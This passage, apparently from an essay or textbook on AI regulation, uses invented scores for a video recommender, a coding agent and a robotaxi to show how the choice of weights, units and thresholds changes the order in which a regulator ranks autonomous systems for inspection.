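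### Why the weights determine the ranking

A profile preserves information, but the regulator still has only 20 inspectors for 2,000 systems. To see the effect of turning profiles into a ranking, suppose an assessor scores three systems out of 10 for what they do in practice. The scores are invented.

| | Video recommender | Coding agent | Level 4 taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discretion** | 3. It ranks videos for a goal that people set. | 8. It plans its own work from a short request. | 5. It chooses every manoeuvre but not the destination. |
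| **Scope** | 9. It reaches 100 million people and may influence them. | 4. It can change one company's software. | 3. It can hurt its passengers and people nearby. |
| **Unsupervised time** | 8. A gradual change in users could go unnoticed for months. | 5. It sometimes works overnight. | 3. Its passenger would notice most serious errors quickly. |

The coding agent is higher than the taxi on every measure, so it ranks above the taxi however the measures are weighted. The recommender is higher than the coding agent on scope and unsupervised time but lower on discretion, so the table alone doesn't put either above the other. Mathematicians call a ranking that orders only some pairs a *partial order*.

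The usual way to force an order is to add the scores after multiplying each by a weight:

total = w₁ × discretion + w₂ × scope + w₃ × unsupervised time

The three weights add up to 1. The next table compares an assessor who puts most weight on scope (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2) with one who puts most weight on discretion (0.8, 0.1 and 0.1).

| | Mostly scope | Mostly discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Video recommender** | 7.6 | 4.1 |
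| **Coding agent** | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| **Level 4 taxi** | 3.4 | 4.6 |

The recommender drops from first to last, although the systems have not changed. With these scores, the recommender ranks above the coding agent whenever 5w₂ + 3w₃ is greater than 5w₁. Two assessors who agree on every fact in the profile could still rank the systems differently because they are worried about different things.

#### Equal weights are also a choice

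An assessor who weights the three measures equally to stay neutral would give the recommender 6.7, the coding agent 5.7 and the taxi 3.7. But if a colleague splits scope into two measures, people affected and systems affected, and weights all four equally, scope's share of the weight rises from a third to a half, even though nobody has explicitly decided that it matters more.

The choice of units can also introduce a hidden weight. An assessor could give one point of scope for each power of ten in the number of people affected, so that 100 million people score 8 and 1,000 people score 3. If the score were instead proportional to the number of people, with 100 million still scoring 8, 1,000 people would score 0.00008, and every system except the very largest would have almost no scope. Both methods are defensible, but they differ greatly in how much weight they give to reach.

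Even the individual scores depend on debatable judgments. The recommender scores 3 for discretion because it makes only one kind of choice. An assessor who counted choices instead could give it a 10, since it makes ten billion a day. It would then score higher than the coding agent on all three measures and rank above it whatever weights were used.

The table's grades also cover a whole recommendation service but only one coding agent and one car. If the taxi's operator installed the same faulty update in 3,000 cars, grading the whole fleet would make sense. The scope grade might then rise from 3 for one car to 6 for the fleet, above the coding agent's, and the assessor could no longer rank the two without weights. Anthropic's or OpenAI's coding agents would also score much higher for scope if the assessor graded all copies in use as one system.

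#### Could risk supply the weights?

A shared scale could weight each measure by how much it contributes to harm, as the multiplying formula in the previous section does. If everyone agreed on which harms counted and could express them in one unit, such as dollars, the weights would depend on evidence instead of taste.

Some harms can be compared by their cost in money. A company can estimate the cost of a deleted database, and an insurer can estimate the cost of a crash. It is much harder to put a price on making 100 million people slightly angrier about politics. Researchers don't know how large or lasting that effect is, and even if they did, people would still disagree about how bad it was, partly because they have different values.

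### When one scale is good enough

A shared scale works best for systems of the same kind. Suppose a company runs two video recommenders for the same audience. One plans for long-term engagement, while the other only lists the newest videos from channels that people follow. The first has more discretion, could influence more of what people want, and has effects that would take longer to notice. It ranks higher however these three factors are weighted, so combining them into a single grade loses little information. The same is true of two versions of a coding agent if the newer one has wider access, vaguer instructions and fewer checks.

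Autonomy can also be used to decide which systems a rule covers, as in the EU AI Act. A regulator might require a basic record of every system that scores above a low threshold on any measure. This would cover both the recommender and the coding agent without ranking them by autonomy. A threshold on the weighted total would be riskier, because a system could score very high on one measure and still stay below it. With equal weights and a threshold of 5, a system that scored 10 for scope and 2 for everything else would total 4.7 and be exempt.

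The regulator with 20 inspectors could still use a weighted ranking if it publishes the weights and tries several others. If a system stays near the top under every set of weights the inspectors consider reasonable, they can visit it early without settling which measure matters most. If a system moves from first to last, as the recommender does here, its rank depends more on the weights than on the system itself, and the inspectors should look at its separate scores before deciding.
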